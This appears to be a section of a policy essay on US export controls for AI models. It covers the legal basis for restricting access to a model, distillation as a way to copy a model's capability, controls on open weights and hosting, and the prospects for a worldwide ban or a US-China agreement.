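Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. In 2016 the department itself wrote that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. The House has since passed a bill on remote access, which suggests that the department doesn't already have the power to control it.

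The department could answer that access to a model is nearly as good as possession, because a user can extract much of the model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Customers can, with effort, recover source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because recovering source code this way is slow and inefficient, while distillation seems to be a cheap and practical way to train a rival model.

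Rozenshtein thinks it is at least plausible that the department has the authority. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If hacking tools are controlled, a model's instructions for building one might count as technology. But this argument would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use, and the letter named the models rather than their answers.

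Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left the question unsettled.

The law is even harder to apply to open weights, because export regulations exempt software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review suggested that even Anthropic might be able to use this exemption, and it fits published weights much better. The courts have also not settled whether weights are a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections in case weights count as speech.

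### Distillation: taking the ability without the weights

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights, but it can acquire many of the same skills at a much lower cost than developing them from scratch.

The measures that protect the weights file do little to stop a company from copying a model's capability through its answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at four bytes a token, take up 8 gigabytes, about a two-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3's weights, and the service is designed to send answers to customers. A developer can look for accounts that ask suspiciously many or systematic questions and close them, but a determined company can spread its questions over many accounts, some of which will look like ordinary business use.

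In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use it, often on their own models, and it isn't in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so the American complaint is more about breaking those terms and getting around access limits than about the method.

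Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but can't make them match or pass it. This is plausible, because a model trained to imitate another has no obvious way to learn what the other can't do. It can still overtake the other model if its developer adds other training, and DeepSeek's improvements in efficiency show that Chinese companies have ideas of their own.

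Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to measure how much distillation contributes to a model. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build it. But when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days, three before the shutdown and 15 after it. That might be long enough to improve a nearly finished model, but not to account for most of what Kimi K3 could do. Moonshot could also have distilled earlier Claude models over a much longer period, which would fit The Decoder's suggestion that Kimi K3 learned largely from Anthropic's models.

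Stopping distillation altogether would probably mean not selling access to the model. If developers do sell access, they can still make distillation slower and more expensive, and governments can punish companies they catch doing it.

### Copies that are already public

The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption and investigated the creator of PGP, a free encryption program, for exporting munitions. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) concludes that the policy put American companies at a disadvantage for no real gain in security, because the software was freely available around the world. According to the article, frontier AI differs because the best models run as services that their owners control and need datacentre-scale hardware. Only the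 hardware requirement applies to open weights.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the danger after a model's weights are published, but only if they are applied at the right points. These include the supply of computing power and the services that help customers adapt a model, according to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. Khawam thinks controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles.

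Computing power is the more useful of the two to control. Few people own enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3. The rest would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could check who they are and refuse. This could hinder a criminal group that wanted to run many copies. But the group could still run a smaller model on its own machines, or rent from a company in a country that doesn't require these checks.

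Controls on adaptation services would stop a different group. A foreign army or company without its own AI engineers might need specialists to turn a general model into a useful tool, and export law could forbid American firms to help. But someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse requests doesn't need that help.

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which means American suppliers would need a licence to export to them. Listing Moonshot would make its next model harder to build, but wouldn't remove Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare also describes a proposal to hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

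Liability for hosts would have a large commercial effect but a smaller effect on misuse. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. American cloud companies would presumably stop hosting them, and many customers would switch to something else. But the people most likely to misuse a model can run it themselves or use a foreign host. Sites that share weights would also have to recognise altered copies under new names, and Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

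A ban on business use would miss most dangerous users, as Amodei argued in July. It might also increase the share of dangerous models in circulation. Just Security predicts that if the United States shut down its open-weight development, universities, start-ups and foreign governments would build on Chinese models, which have so far had weaker safeguards. Export controls on open models would also do little to prevent misuse inside the United States, since export law concerns foreigners.

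### What a worldwide ban would require

To keep a published model away from everyone, governments would have to make it a crime to possess the weights and find the people who had them. One permissive country would undo the ban, because a company could move its work to a subsidiary there, and a rogue system or an engineered disease wouldn't stay within that country's borders. The United States, China, Russia and the European Union would all have to take part.

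Open models trail closed ones by a few months, so governments would also have to act within that time. The Commerce Department switched off Fable with a letter in about a day, but it still hadn't issued the replacement for its rule on closed weights more than a year after it stopped enforcing that rule. A treaty would take much longer, unless governments had negotiated it in advance.

Enforcement would be the most intrusive part. Decades of copyright law haven't stopped people from sharing films, and images of child sexual abuse still circulate despite severe penalties and extensive policing. A file of weights fits on a portable drive, and its owner can encrypt it. To find nearly every copy, the police would have to be able to search private computers everywhere without first suspecting the owner, which is similar to the surveillance Bostrom considered for a vulnerable world. Few democracies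 would accept this before a catastrophe, and if they accepted it afterwards, the copies would already have spread.

This is a convincing argument against relying on a ban on possession, but a weaker one against an agreement to stop publication, because that agreement would only have to bind the developers that can train such models. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and, by one count, all 50 of the top-ranked models. For now, an agreement between their governments would cover almost every likely source of these models.

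China has begun to give itself the power to restrict exports of AI models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering such exports immediately, before the list was final. As with the American order, it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing isn't closing off its open models now but wants it known that it can.

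Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests, which are narrower than a ban, but he accepts that they too would work only if China took part. He thinks limited cooperation to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. A pandemic would kill people in both the US and China whoever started it, so neither government gains by allowing the release of a dangerous biology model. This shared interest doesn't extend to hacking, which both governments use against each other.

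Everyone could see a company violate an agreement on biology by publishing weights, but by then the violation would be irreversible. Each government would therefore have to test models before release and trust the other to do the same. Amodei's other proposals make this trust harder to build, because they are designed to keep China's AI behind America's. If training methods keep improving at their past rate, training a model as capable as today's best will take an eighth as much computation in two years. Developers in many more countries will be able to afford it, so an agreement between two governments would cover a smaller share of them each year.
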